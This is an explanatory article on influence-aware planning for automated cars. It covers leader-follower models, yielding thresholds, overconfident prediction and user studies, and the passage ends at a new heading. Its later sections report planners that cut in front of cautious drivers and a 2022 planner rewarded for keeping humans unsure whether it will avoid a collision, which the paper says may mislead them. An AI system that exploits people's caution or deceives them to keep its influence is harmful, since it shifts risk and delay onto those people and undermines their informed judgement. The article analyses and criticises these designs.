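# Does influence-aware driving manipulate or exploit human caution?

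## What is influence-aware driving?

Influence-aware driving is a planning method for automated vehicles, which are driven by software with or without a human supervisor. An influence-aware planner predicts how people nearby will respond to each manoeuvre the vehicle could make, and uses those predictions to choose one. The idea comes from robotics, where planning software had mostly treated people as moving obstacles. In 2016 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published a formulation that much later work builds on. The method is appealing because drivers often have to settle who goes first, and they do so by watching one another. The worry is that if people reliably brake when a car moves in front of them, software that predicts this can move in front and rely on them to brake.

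For example, an automated car may need to merge left from the right-hand lane of a motorway. A human driver is slightly behind it in the left lane, and the space ahead of her is long enough for another car only if she slows down. She has the right of way (legal priority where their paths cross), so she doesn't have to let the car in. But she will probably brake if it starts to move across, since most people would rather lose a few seconds than damage their car.

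### Two ways to plan the merge

A traditional planner forecasts the human driver's path, then plans a route that avoids it. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), lists the usual forecasts: the other car will hold its speed, follow one of a set of known trajectories, or stray only within fixed bounds. None of these forecasts changes in response to what the automated car does. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) calls this approach "predict then plan". In the merge scene, the planner forecasts that the human will drive through the space the automated car needs, so it merges behind the human. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting behaviour as physically safe, but defensive and opaque.

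An influence-aware planner predicts how a human driver will respond to each plan it considers. It predicts, for example, that she will keep her present speed if the car stays in its lane, but brake and open a gap if the car drifts left. The planner scores both outcomes and chooses to merge ahead of her if the score gives enough weight to progress. A poster for the 2016 work by Sadigh and colleagues shows a car that treats the human as a moving obstacle merging behind her, and a car with a model of her reactions merging in front. Her braking in the second case is induced yielding, because the automated car's own motion caused it.

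Influence-aware driving uses four components, including a reward function and a response model. The reward function assigns each moment of driving a number, with higher numbers being better. In Sadigh's thesis, it is a weighted sum of features: distance from the road's edges and from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading, and nearness to other cars. The penalty for nearness extends farther along the direction of travel than to the sides. The weights determine how much closeness to other cars is acceptable for a given gain in speed. The response model predicts what the person would do if the car carried out a candidate plan.

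The car's behaviour depends partly on the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the planner adds up reward. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) compared a short-horizon planner with planners that had a longer-range strategic layer on top. In one scenario the short-horizon car merged slowly in front of the human, while the others merged quickly. In another it overtook her but never merged. The car's behaviour also depends on which movements the response model allows the human. When the model kept her at her own lateral position, the car swung into the right lane, overtook at almost 5 metres per second above its target speed and merged back. When the model let her move sideways, the car pressed her from behind and overtook once she had changed lanes, which Fisac and colleagues call "tailgating".

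Replanning keeps this from being reckless. The software carries out only the first step of its plan, observes what the human did, and recomputes the whole plan. If she has not braked, the car can abandon the merge and pull in behind her.

### The 2016 formulation

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) formulated this mathematically in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. The natural starting point is a two-player game in which neither player knows the other's reward function. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives three reasons for not solving that game directly. The computation is intractable. The game has many equilibria (pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone), and the software cannot determine which one the human is playing. Finally, people do not solve games in their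 heads when they drive.

So the Berkeley group simplified. The car is the leader and the human is the follower, who takes the car's plan as given and does the best she can for herself. Write x for the present state of the road, c for the car's plan (a sequence of steering and acceleration commands over the horizon), h for the human's, R for the car's total reward and H for hers. For any plan c, her modelled response is

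ĥ(c) = the h that maximises H(x, c, h)

and the car's choice is

ĉ = the c that maximises R(x, c, ĥ(c)).

The planner takes a candidate plan, computes the human's best response to it, scores the two together by the car's own reward, then adjusts the plan and repeats. It uses the human's reward H only to predict her response and does not count it in the score.

The search for a better plan follows a gradient, which shows where influence comes in:

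dR/dc = ∂R/∂c + (∂R/∂h) × (dĥ/dc)

The first term is what the car gains directly by changing its plan. The second is what it gains by way of the human: how much her behaviour matters to the car's reward, times how much her behaviour shifts when the car's plan does. For a planner with a fixed forecast, dĥ/dc is zero and the second term vanishes. Sadigh and her co-authors computed it with a standard trick. At the human's best response the slope of H with respect to h is zero, and the way h must move to keep that slope at zero as c changes is

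dĥ/dc = −(∂²H/∂h²)⁻¹ (∂²H/∂h∂c).

All of this needs a formula for H, which the group learned from data. They recorded a single human driver in a simulator, among automated cars on precomputed routes, and applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour. Under this method, a trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its reward, and the group chose the feature weights that made the recorded driving most probable.

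The model depends heavily on two assumptions about the human driver: she can foresee the car's plan, and she does not try to influence the car in return. Sadigh defends the first because the planning horizon is short, but concedes that the model would fail in adversarial situations. Later planners relax the model. One by He and colleagues lets the human be leader or follower, continually estimates which role she has taken, and allows her to switch when she sees what the car is doing. In their simulated intersection, the first vehicle to reach a line 6.5 metres before the point where the paths meet has the right of way, and the planner looks for a trajectory that will get the human to yield it to the car.

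### What the cars did

Three manoeuvres made the 2016 work well known. The car merged in front of a driver to slow her down, and it positioned itself across two lanes to move a driver into a third. At a four-way stop where a human driver was also waiting, it backed up a little, and the human went first. Nobody had written a rule for any of these manoeuvres. Nextgov's *These Robots Act Differently When You're Around* (2016) reported that the backing up surprised the researchers. Dragan explained in the article that the response model had learned from highway driving that people speed up when they have more space, so the planner made more space. A car rolling backwards is also even less likely to hit anyone than one standing still.

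These behaviours "emerged" only in a qualified sense, because in the main tests Sadigh and colleagues added a term to the car's reward for the effect they wanted on the human. For the first manoeuvre, this was a penalty on the square of the human's speed, and for the second, a reward for the human's position to the left or right. The planner found its own way to produce the effects the experimenters chose. Sadigh and colleagues also report that the car merges in front of people to reach its own goal faster even without such a term, which is more telling for a critic. The tests used a simple simulator with one human driver at a time, and the planned effects appeared with real people as well as with the modelled human.

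Influence does not always leave the person worse off. The reversing car lets the human cross the junction because, as Dragan notes, its reward in that test was higher if the person went first. The same equations can produce a courteous car or a selfish one, depending on what goes into R. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018), for example, describes a planner that maximises αR + (1 − α)H, where α is a "selfishness factor". The planner ignores the human's interests at α = 1 and gives them the same weight as the car's at α = 0.5. Predicting people's responses and disregarding their interests are separate design choices, although the 2016 formulation makes both.

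### Influence, and why engineers want it

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that fits all these planners. A new robot policy is influential if it has a higher expected total reward than the robot's initial policy and the human behaves differently from her baseline when she meets it. By this definition, a car that startles a driver and gains nothing by it has affected her without influencing her. Merging ahead of the human qualifies as influence because she brakes and the car gets its lane sooner. Reversing at the junction also qualifies. The definition does not depend on whether the human ends up better or worse off, whether she noticed, or whether she would have agreed.

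On that definition, ordinary drivers influence each other all day, and the case for letting automated cars do the same starts from that fact. A planner that only looks for space nobody else will use may find none in dense traffic. Human drivers leave gaps too short to enter unless someone slows, and a planner that does not model the slowing will treat all of those gaps as closed. Dragan mentions cars that get stuck at four-way stops or never get to merge on a highway. Nextgov explains that four-way stops are difficult for a different reason. People roll past the line, stop, inch forward and stop again, and a cautious machine can treat each movement as a reason to stay put. A car stopped on a slip road is not obviously safe either, and the interests of the people queuing behind it also matter.

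*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes the resulting actions as "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". Part of the claim to safety rests on an extension of the planner that estimates whether the other driver is paying attention. In her thesis, Sadigh gave the software two models of the human, one attentive and one distracted, with the distracted one putting less weight on avoiding collisions. She then added a reward for reducing uncertainty about which model fits the driver. The car nudges towards the other lane, and the software monitors the other driver's reaction. If the driver responds, the car completes the merge; if the driver seems distracted, it returns to its lane. This is roughly what a careful human does, and it is plainly better than merging without checking. But the car also creates a small conflict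 to find out how the other driver handles it.

The engineers also recognize that too much influence could be harmful. Sagheb and colleagues warn that cars that repeatedly merge in front of people may make them drive more aggressively, and their experiments suggest that such manoeuvres become less effective with repetition.

### Four different complaints

Someone who objects to the merge ahead may mean that the car is pushy, that it shifts risk onto other people, that it exploits them, or that it manipulates them. Evidence for one of these objections often doesn't support the others.

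A car's pushiness, or assertiveness, is its readiness to claim space or priority before others have given it. An observer can measure this from gaps and speeds without judging anybody. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) think that cars drift from too conservative to too aggressive as their optimisation improves, which is a claim about assertiveness in this sense.

The complaint about risk is that the prediction may be wrong. The merge relies on the human driver to prevent a collision, and if she is looking at her phone or the lorry behind her is too close, she shares the harm from a plan she had no part in making. Pushy driving does not always create this danger. In a queue at walking pace, a car can force its way in and still have ample room to stop. A timid car can also endanger the driver behind by stopping where nobody expects it.

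The merge exploits the driver if it takes unfair advantage of her situation or disposition, in this case her caution, which here means her readiness to yield when a conflict is possible. Judging that requires a standard of fairness, which we can't get from trajectories or crash statistics. An ambulance, for example, delays everyone in its path and puts them at some risk without exploiting them. The charge of exploitation is more plausible against a planner that estimates driving styles and merges in front of careful drivers because they are careful, while avoiding reckless ones.

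Influence is manipulative when it tricks or pressures another driver or bypasses her judgement, though accounts differ on which of these is essential. A car that moves across in plain view and will complete the merge gives her accurate information, even if the manoeuvre is rude. A feint that the software would abandon if she held her speed is a better candidate for manipulation. The way robotics researchers use the word doesn't settle which cases count. Sagheb and colleagues write of robots "manipulating the human's behavior" wherever a robot changes it and does better as a result, which would include a car that backs up to let someone else go first.

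## Why would a planner that expects people to yield become pushy?

An influence-aware planner can become pushy even if nothing in its reward favours aggression. It is enough that the planner confidently predicts people will brake and that its reward ignores the burden braking puts on them, as is the case in the 2016 Berkeley formulation.

### The yielding threshold

Take the motorway merge again, and suppose that the car can only go first or wait. Let p be the probability that the human yields if the car goes. Let G be the car's gain from going first, compared with waiting, and L its loss if it goes and she does not yield. L is an average over several outcomes: usually the car abandons the merge and loses a few seconds, and occasionally the two cars collide. If waiting scores zero, the expected value of going is

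pG − (1 − p)L.

The car goes when pG > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L/(G + L).

The right-hand side is the yielding threshold. With the invented numbers G = 4 and L = 36, the threshold is 36/40, or 0.9. If a driver yields 97% of the time, the expected value of going ahead of her is 0.97 × 4 − 0.03 × 36 = +2.80, so the car cuts in. If a driver yields 60% of the time, the expected value is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 36 = −12, so the car doesn't cut in.

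This calculation ignores the burden that braking places on the human. Going is worth +2.80 to the car whether she slows slightly or brakes hard. Suppose braking is a loss of 3 to her on the same scale, and the designer subtracts that from the car's score whenever she yields. The value of going becomes 0.97 × (4 − 3) − 0.03 × 36 = −0.11, so the car waits. It would now go only if her probability of yielding were above 36/37, or about 0.973, and hers is 0.97.

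The braking charge does not stop every merge. If a driver yields 99% of the time, merging still has a positive score (+0.63), and it's hard to object to that merge based on its combined effect, because the car gains 4 and she loses 3. But if L covers only the harm to the car and its passengers, the score also omits the harm a crash would do to her. Counting an equal harm to her doubles L to 72 and, with the braking charge in place, raises the threshold to about 0.986.

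Planners do not usually contain this inequality explicitly, but they make the same comparison when they score candidate plans. The 2016 formulation is an extreme case because it predicts one best response to each plan and gives no weight to any other. If the modelled human prefers braking to colliding, she brakes whenever braking is the only way to avoid a collision, so p is effectively 1. The term (1 − p)L is then zero, however large L is. The planner still penalizes passing close to her, but it doesn't account for the possibility that she won't brake.

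### Careful drivers get cut off

Suppose that half the drivers on the road yield 97% of the time and half yield 60% of the time. A planner that cannot tell them apart has to use the average, 78.5%, which is below the 0.9 threshold for cutting in, so it waits for everybody. A planner that can tell them apart cuts in front of the first group and waits for the second, so better prediction makes the car pushier, but only towards cautious drivers. Its average score per encounter rises from zero to 1.40, and all of the improvement comes from encounters with drivers who brake reliably.

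The remaining failures also fall on cautious drivers, because the car tries to merge only ahead of people it expects to yield. In three of every hundred merges, a driver who normally yields doesn't, perhaps because she is checking her mirror or the sun is in her eyes. Selecting cautious drivers does prevent most failures. A car that pushed in front of everyone would fail 43 times in 200 encounters, 40 of them with the less yielding group.

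A planner that starts without information about the driver in the next lane can test her to find out what kind of driver she is. In the example, finding out is worth up to 1.40 to the car, so it will nudge towards her and watch her reaction if it loses less than that by doing so. The calculation again leaves out what she loses from the nudge.

This is close to what Sadigh built. Her thesis chapter on information gathering starts by observing that some drivers will never brake to let a car in, while others are defensive and will gladly make room. She tested the method with eight people in a driving simulator, who either watched the road or played a game on a phone. The software assigned an average probability of 0.66 to "attentive" when the driver was paying attention and 0.34 when she was distracted, and active nudging identified the driver's state better than passive observation did. As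 in the merge described earlier, the car went ahead at a simulated intersection only if the driver was attentive. This is safer than going ahead of a distracted driver, but it means a driver can lose her turn because she is paying attention.

*Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues, 2023) applies similar reasoning to a motorway slip road. Its planner infers each driver's aggressiveness and attentiveness from past movements and simulates the likely results of merging or giving way. In one test it merged ahead of a driver with a normal style because it predicted that he would probably yield. In the simulator, a driver on the main road yields if the merging car's time to the merge is less than (1 − ψ) times his own, where ψ is his aggressiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. The most timid driver (ψ = 0)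 yields whenever the merging car would get there first, and the most aggressive (ψ = 1) never yields. A planner that learns ψ can therefore pick out the drivers who will yield if it pushes in.

### What the selfish cars did in 2018

Sun and colleagues traced the shift towards aggressive driving to planners with game-theoretic models, which would cut people off or inch forward at intersections to go first. Earlier cars also had selfish rewards, but these did little harm while the software stayed out of people's way. Once a planner can predict that people will make room, the same reward leads it to push ahead.

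They demonstrated this in simulation, at one-tenth scale, with a horizon of one second. In three scenarios, a car with a purely selfish reward forces a human driver to brake. In the first, both cars start at 0.85 metres per second, and the selfish car merges in front of her with a small gap. In the second, it immediately turns left across her path as she drives straight on. In the third, it pulls out into the oncoming lane, where she is driving, to get around an obstacle.

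Sun and colleagues then added a courtesy term, which penalizes the car according to how much worse off it leaves the human than she would have been in some better alternative. This term applies the braking penalty from the worked example to whole trajectories. Choosing the alternative is difficult, and the choice affects whether the car is judged to impose on her. As they raised the weight on the term, the merging car left a larger gap, until the human could hold her speed. When both cars started slightly faster, at 0.9 metres per second, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind her. The turning car waited in the middle of the intersection until the human had passed.

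The simulated human in these tests responds exactly as the planner predicts, so the tests isolate the effect of the planner's objective. Even with perfect forecasts, the car makes people brake if the objective doesn't penalize their braking.

Human drivers push in too, as a defender of assertive cars could point out, but they apparently do so with some restraint. Sun and colleagues fitted reward functions to 100 lane changes recorded on Interstate 80 in California and tested them on 53 others. The reward function with a courtesy term reproduced the human trajectories more closely. Part of this courtesy may be self-interest, since a wide gap also protects the driver who is merging. Still, the result counts against treating the selfish planner as a copy of ordinary driving.

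### Seeing a driver yield and making her yield

So far we have assumed that p is correct. In practice, the planner estimates p from recorded traffic, and the way people merge can make that estimate too high.

In another invented example, 1,000 encounters are recorded at a slip road. In 600 of them, the driver on the main road is willing to let someone in and soon eases off. The other 400 drivers intend to keep going, though half of them would brake if somebody forced the issue. The merging drivers watch for this and go ahead of 570 of the willing drivers and only 10 of the unwilling ones, of whom 5 brake. The recordings thus contain 580 merges, and the other driver yielded in 575 of them, or 99%. But if an automated car goes first in every such encounter, before anyone has eased off, only 800 of the 1,000 drivers will yield. With G = 4 and L = 36, the planner predicts from the recordings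 that going has a value of about +3.7, when the true value is −4.

Much of the yielding in the recordings was the other driver's own choice, and the merging car went because of it. A model trained to predict what drivers did, given that the car merged, therefore learns to associate merging with drivers who were already letting the car in. But a merge the planner is only considering is not evidence that the other driver will let it in.

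The risk comes from a technique called conditional behavior prediction. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) poses the planner's question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" and answers it with a model trained on large datasets of logged driving. During training, the model receives one road user's future path as an extra input and learns to predict another's. In *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (2022), Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka object that the model learns how people behave when another car is *observed* to take a path, whereas the planner needs to know how they'll behave if its own car is *made* to take it. In the notation of causal inference, the model learns p(h | r) and the planner needs p(h | do(r)), where r is the automated car's trajectory and h is the human's.

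In one example, a car plans to enter a roundabout aggressively, although a human driver already on it has the right of way. A conditional model gives a probability of 1.0 that she yields, as if she knew the plan in advance. An interventional model gives 0.7, because she learns what the car is doing only as it happens and may already be going. The probabilities are illustrative, but only the conditional model's exceeds the 0.9 threshold.

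Tang and colleagues also worked through a case where they could calculate both answers. Two cars are each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human is driving at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5. Both normally follow a standard formula for driver behaviour, with random variation, and the car that would arrive sooner has priority. One option for the robot is to accelerate hard to 10 metres per second. Under the formula it would rarely do this unless the human was already slowing, so the conditional model treats the acceleration as evidence that she is. It predicts that she always yields and that the cars never collide. When Tang and colleagues simulated the manoeuvre itself, some runs ended in a collision. The human sometimes didn't yield, and when she did, she started braking much later than the conditional model predicted.

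Tang and colleagues then looked for the same fault in Trajectron++, a leading prediction model of the time, using nuScenes, a public collection of recorded driving. People can't react to a movement that hasn't happened yet, so the automated car's path between two and six seconds ahead shouldn't help predict what others do in the first two seconds, but in Trajectron++ it did. The later path was split into two stretches, and by one measure of error each contributed about a third as much as the path over the first two seconds, though the contributions varied widely between scenes. When they closed the channel that leaked the later path into the predictions, its contributions fell to roughly zero. They did not test what a car using the model would do on the road.

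Standard accuracy tests don't catch this, because they use recordings in which nobody forced another driver to yield. On one measure, which scores the probability the model gave to what happened, the leaky version improved by 13.4% over a model with no knowledge of the car's path, and the corrected version by only 4.8%. A developer who picks the model that scores best on these tests will tend to pick the overconfident one.

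*MotionLM* (2023), which describes a forecasting model built like a language model, reports a similar pattern. Predictions that used the other car's whole future path were slightly more accurate than predictions that used only the part it had already driven at each step. The paper still calls the second kind especially important for judging the safety of a car's proposed plans.

A planner that gets the timing right can still be overconfident. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) describes a planner that predicts what a driver would do if the automated car were absent, then attributes any change from that prediction to the car. The paper concedes that the driver may be braking for somebody three cars ahead, but calls the simplification useful. The simplification also makes the planner overestimate the car's influence.

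Another gap in the data is the lack of failures. Arbabi and colleagues trained their response model on collision-free driving and found that it predicted poorly in near-collision situations. Plans that looked reasonable under the model could be "catastrophic when executed". This weakness matters because L is supposed to measure the outcome when someone fails to yield.

Even modest errors in the model of the human can make the car's plan unsafe. Sadigh let the human's true reward differ from the learned one by up to a fixed amount, then searched for the most damaging human driving within that limit. In a lane change, the car's plan stayed free of collisions until the allowed error reached 0.11, but at an intersection an error of 0.025 was enough to cause one. She settled on 0.1 as a realistic error after asking a person to compare pairs of trajectories 100 times, and at that level only the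 lane-change plan avoids a collision. This worst-case search doesn't measure how often such a collision would happen, but it shows that the intersection plan depended on the human being very close to the model.

### What recent planners fix

Researchers still want planners to account for people's responses because cars that don't can get stuck, a failure that *INTERACT* (2026) calls the "frozen-robot problem". In recent work, they therefore try to predict those responses without overestimating them.

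Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* that planners that base their forecasts of other drivers on the car's own plan treat the car as the leader, and so implicitly expect others to yield. Their own planner generates many candidate trajectories for the car. For each one, it samples several ways the surrounding drivers might respond, weights these by likelihood, and calculates the probability of a collision. The higher this probability, the worse the plan scores, and plans above a set limit receive a large extra penalty.

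They compared it with four alternatives that used the same prediction model and optimiser. In the scenario below, the car joins from a slip road while another vehicle approaches, and the simulated drivers range from cooperative to uncooperative. Each planner made 20 runs.

| How the planner forecasts other drivers | Collision rate | Time to merge | Distance kept after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the car's own plan | 10% | 11.5 s | 14.8 m |
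| Uses only the car's previous plan | 25% | 7.84 s | 7.14 m |
| Uses the single most likely response to each plan | 20% | 7.49 s | 7.73 m |
| Samples several responses, with probabilities that stay fixed | 15% | 9.13 s | 7.84 m |
| Samples several responses and updates their probabilities (Mustafa and colleagues) | 0% | 8.28 s | 6.98 m |

The three alternatives that took the car's plan into account merged sooner and crashed more often than the one that ignored it. Mustafa and colleagues attribute the crashes to overly optimistic predictions, which led the planners to underestimate the risk. Each planner had only 20 runs, so a 10% collision rate means two crashes. A planner with a true collision rate of 10% would complete 20 runs without a crash about one time in eight. The results are therefore stronger evidence that overconfidence is dangerous than that the new planner prevents it.

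The first row matters to the other side of the argument because the planner that ignored its own influence was timid and slow, yet still crashed twice. In a separate test with an unprotected left turn, it deadlocked in 15% of runs, compared with 5% for the new planner.

The new planner did not become less pushy. It kept the shortest average distance in the table, and when changing into an occupied neighbouring lane it completed the merge in 75% of runs, compared with 37.5% for the planner that ignored its own influence. Mustafa and colleagues describe it assertively occupying a lane to get a clear response from the other driver, then committing if that driver yields and holding back otherwise. Its score has terms for following the route, keeping up speed and avoiding collisions, but no term for making other people brake. With a more accurate p, such a car should have fewer failed merges,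 but it also gets better at identifying drivers it can cut in front of.

Other groups use simulation to get data on how drivers respond. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) runs a learned driving policy for every vehicle in the scene, which lets the planner compare what happens if the automated car proceeds with what happens if it yields. *BranchDrive* (2026) supplies simulated scenes in which the car takes different actions from the same starting situation, with thirteen trajectories branching from each. Its main evaluation covers 606 independent situations. Simulating several actions avoids the main weakness of road recordings, which show only the action that somebody actually chose. But simulated drivers yield according to rules set by their designers or learned from training data, and *BranchDrive* states that its comparisons are not exact causal effects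 and do not establish safety on real roads.

### When pushiness does not follow

The threshold also shows that uncertainty can make a planner that models people's responses wait. If the planner is very uncertain whether a driver will yield, p is likely to fall below the threshold, as it did for the 78.5% average. But the response model has to represent that uncertainty. If it returns only the most likely response, the planner treats a 60% chance of yielding as certain. And if probing carries little penalty, the planner may not stay uncertain for long.

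A large collision cost has a similar effect. At G = 4, raising L from 36 to 396 lifts the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99, so the car no longer pushes in front of the driver with a 97% chance of yielding. A hard limit on collision risk does this more directly, because no gain in speed can outweigh it. Neither helps much if the estimate of p is far too high, because the planner then calculates almost no risk to penalise. Both also protect against crashes rather than inconvenience, so in slow traffic a car might still make people brake all day without putting anyone in real danger.

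The threshold also depends on the gain, G. On a quiet road the car loses almost nothing by merging behind the human, so G is small and the threshold is high. In dense traffic, waiting may mean missing the exit or stopping at the end of the slip road, so G is larger. At G = 12, the threshold falls to 0.75. The car is therefore pushiest in dense traffic, which is also where it has the strongest case for pushing.

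Finally, the objective can penalise the planner for its effects on other drivers. Arbabi and colleagues give their planner 5 points for completing a merge and subtract 0.3 for each decision step of delay. They also subtract 5 if another driver has to brake at 4 metres per second squared or harder, and 10 if the merge leaves too little time between the car and the vehicle behind. They added this last penalty partly to keep the car out of near-collision situations, which their response model predicts badly. Before discounting, the penalty for one hard-braking event equals that for sixteen or seventeen steps of delay, which favours looking for another gap. A planner with this reward will avoid frightening people, but because gentler braking carries no penalty, it can still merge ahead of them whenever it predicts that they will slow down smoothly.

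## Do people keep yielding once they know the car?

A response model is usually trained on data from people who have never encountered the planner that will use it. Drivers who encounter the same software repeatedly can learn what it does and may stop responding as the model predicts. People can also discover that a car always gives way and start pushing in front of it.

### The first few encounters

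Sadigh's group at Berkeley tested the 2016 planner on ten people with at least two years' driving experience, using a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The group compared runs with and without the extra reward term for affecting the human driver.

Participants drove significantly slower when the planner included a term for slowing them (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001, where p is the chance of seeing a difference this large if the planner had no effect). They shifted in the intended direction when it included a term for moving them sideways, and more of them went first at the four-way stop when the car planned for that. No participant responded exactly as the modelled human did. The comparisons pool the runs, so they don't show whether the effect lasted.

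### After thirty-six encounters

Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested whether people keep yielding once they know the car. They used the same kind of leader-follower planner, and each participant met the car 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The 45 online participants watched an animation of the start of each encounter, then chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. Ten people at Virginia Tech drove a simulated car, and the researchers measured how far each driver got in a fixed time.

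The table compares each participant's first and last encounters. The further Z or t is from zero, the stronger the evidence of a change. A minus sign means the later figure was higher.

| Setting | Online: how often people passed | In person: distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Rose (Z = −4.583, p < .001) | Rose (t = −2.4, p < .05) |
| Intersection | Rose (Z = −3.838, p < .001) | Rose (t = −3.1, p < .05) |
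| Roundabout | No clear change (Z = −1.155, p = .248) | Rose (t = −5.6, p < .001) |
| All three | Rose (Z = −5.798, p < .001) | Rose (t = −5.952, p < .001) |

Online participants increasingly ignored the car, while the in-person drivers learned to anticipate and avoid it. Some of the in-person drivers' improvement could have come from getting better at using the simulator, so they first practised on roads without automated cars until they reached expert-level scores.

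At the roundabout, online participants rarely yielded even at the start, so their yielding could not fall much. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that participants already thought they had the right of way. That is plausible but can't fully explain the result, because highway drivers also have priority over a car entering their lane, and there people did yield at first. Perhaps the roundabout rule is clearer, or it is harder to refuse a car that is already moving into the lane. The in-person drivers still covered more ground at the roundabout by the end, possibly because distance also increases when a driver merely slows less.

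The car's objective probably encouraged people to resist. The car had no destination, and its reward was the negative of the human's speed, with 10 subtracted for a collision, so it aimed only to slow people down without crashing. The participants scored points for making progress and lost 100 for a collision. On a real road, drivers might keep making room for a car that needs their lane and delays them by two seconds.

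Some people also become more deferential as they get to know a car. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) describes a case study in which participants drove alongside cars with different automated controllers. Everyone who noticed a difference between the cars reported responding to it. About half overtook early to get away from a car they thought dangerous, and the others kept their distance or let it go first. Yielding can therefore fall on average while some cautious drivers yield as much as ever, and a planner that can identify those drivers will still push in front of them.

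When people do stop yielding, a planner with a fixed response model becomes dangerous. In the earlier merge example, going ahead of a driver who yields 97% of the time had an expected value of +2.80. If she has since learned to yield only 70% of the time, the true value is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 36 = −8. The planner still calculates +2.80, so the car cuts in.

### Planners that allow for learning

In 2022, Sagheb and colleagues tried to remedy this by making the car harder to predict. They tried adding random noise to its controls and rewarding it for taking paths unlike its earlier ones. The version that worked best in their simulations rewarded the car for keeping the human unsure of its objective.

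It works as follows. The car's reward has a task part, such as slowing the human, and a coordination part, such as avoiding a collision. After each encounter, the modelled human updates her belief b about the coordination part, using what the car just did. The planner then maximises

R + λH(b),

where R is the car's ordinary reward, H(b) is the entropy of her belief (a measure of her uncertainty) and λ sets how much that uncertainty counts. If she is 90% sure that the car is trying to avoid a collision, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If she thinks it's a coin toss, the entropy is 1 bit, so the car scores higher when she can't tell. The paper states plainly that robots "may mislead humans" to maintain their influence.

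The researchers tested this with a drone and 11 participants. Each person walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower while the drone flew across their path. Each participant met a standard drone 25 times and an unpredictable one 25 times. The standard drone always backed off when the person came within a set distance. The unpredictable drone switched at random between backing off early and backing off only when the person was very close. It spent significantly less time in reverse than the standard drone (t(327) = 13.02, p < .001), which the researchers took as a sign that people were yielding to it.

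That test counts encounters rather than people, which overstates the evidence from 11 participants. A drone that sometimes waits until the last moment to reverse may also reverse less whatever the person does, which could explain some of the difference. It is uncertain whether the standard drone lost influence here. It reversed for longer in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .09).

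In 2025 Sagheb and colleagues replaced deliberate unpredictability with a more general method, in which the planner models how people change. Let x be the state of the road, c the car's action and h the human's. Then

h = π(x, z)

z′ = f(x, c, h, z, φ)

φ′ = g(x, c, h, φ),

where a prime marks the next value. Here z is the human's present strategy, for example defensive driving, and φ is the rule by which she changes strategy. At first her rule may be to slow down whenever the car merges. After enough merges she may adopt another, such as speeding up to close the gap. Earlier planners leave out the last equation, so they assume that her rule never changes. The new planner infers z and φ from her driving and maximises the car's total reward over all their encounters. It may therefore skip a merge today because merging too often would teach her to block it.

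The researchers first tried this on a simulated human who became more assertive if the car had merged in front of her in more than three of the last six encounters, and defensive again after a crash. Over 100 encounters with each simulated human, the adaptive planner slowed the human more and had fewer collisions than the fixed-model planner.

They then recruited 20 college-age people, 16 of whom had played racing games. Each drove 180 encounters, 30 on a highway and 30 at an intersection with each of three planners: the fixed-model planner, the same planner with random noise, and the adaptive one. At first, all three made people slow down or yield. By the end, participants had found ways around the first two, but the adaptive car was still crossing the intersection ahead of them. Across all encounters, people made less progress with the adaptive planner than with either alternative (p <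 .001 in both settings). They also had fewer collisions with it at the intersection, but on the highway collisions were about as common as with the noisy planner. Participants found the adaptive car harder to predict than the other two and felt they had to change their own driving more.

### Repairing coordination or defeating a defence

Planners like these can reasonably be seen as repairing coordination. A driver who has learned to accelerate at a merging car may cause a crash, and a planner that expects this can avoid it. Planning for the long term also gives the car a reason for restraint that the 2016 formulation lacked, since pushing in now may make people aggressive later. Sagheb and colleagues often use the example of a car that holds a speeding driver to a safe speed. If she learns to dodge that car, she has little claim to the speed she is trying to keep.

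But the cars they tested had a different objective. The reward had no speed limit and penalised all of the human's speed, so the best outcome for the car, short of making her reverse, was for her to stop. Finding a way round such a car meant participants were no longer slowed down by it, and the adaptive planner took that remedy away. On the highway, participants made less progress with the adaptive planner than with the noisy one and crashed about as often, so by their own scoring they were worse off. The intersection is harder to judge. They made less progress there too, but each collision avoided was worth 100 points, and the researchers did not compare participants' total scores.

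The 2022 method is harder to defend as coordination because it works by hiding whether the car will avoid a collision, which other drivers need to know to stay safe. A person who yields because she can't rule out being hit is not coordinating with the car over who goes first.

In these experiments, then, the planners mostly overcame people's defence, but the mathematics does not require this. If the reward counted people's delay and alarm, a car could use the same long-term model to work out when its merges had become a burden and it should wait.

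### Taking advantage of cautious cars

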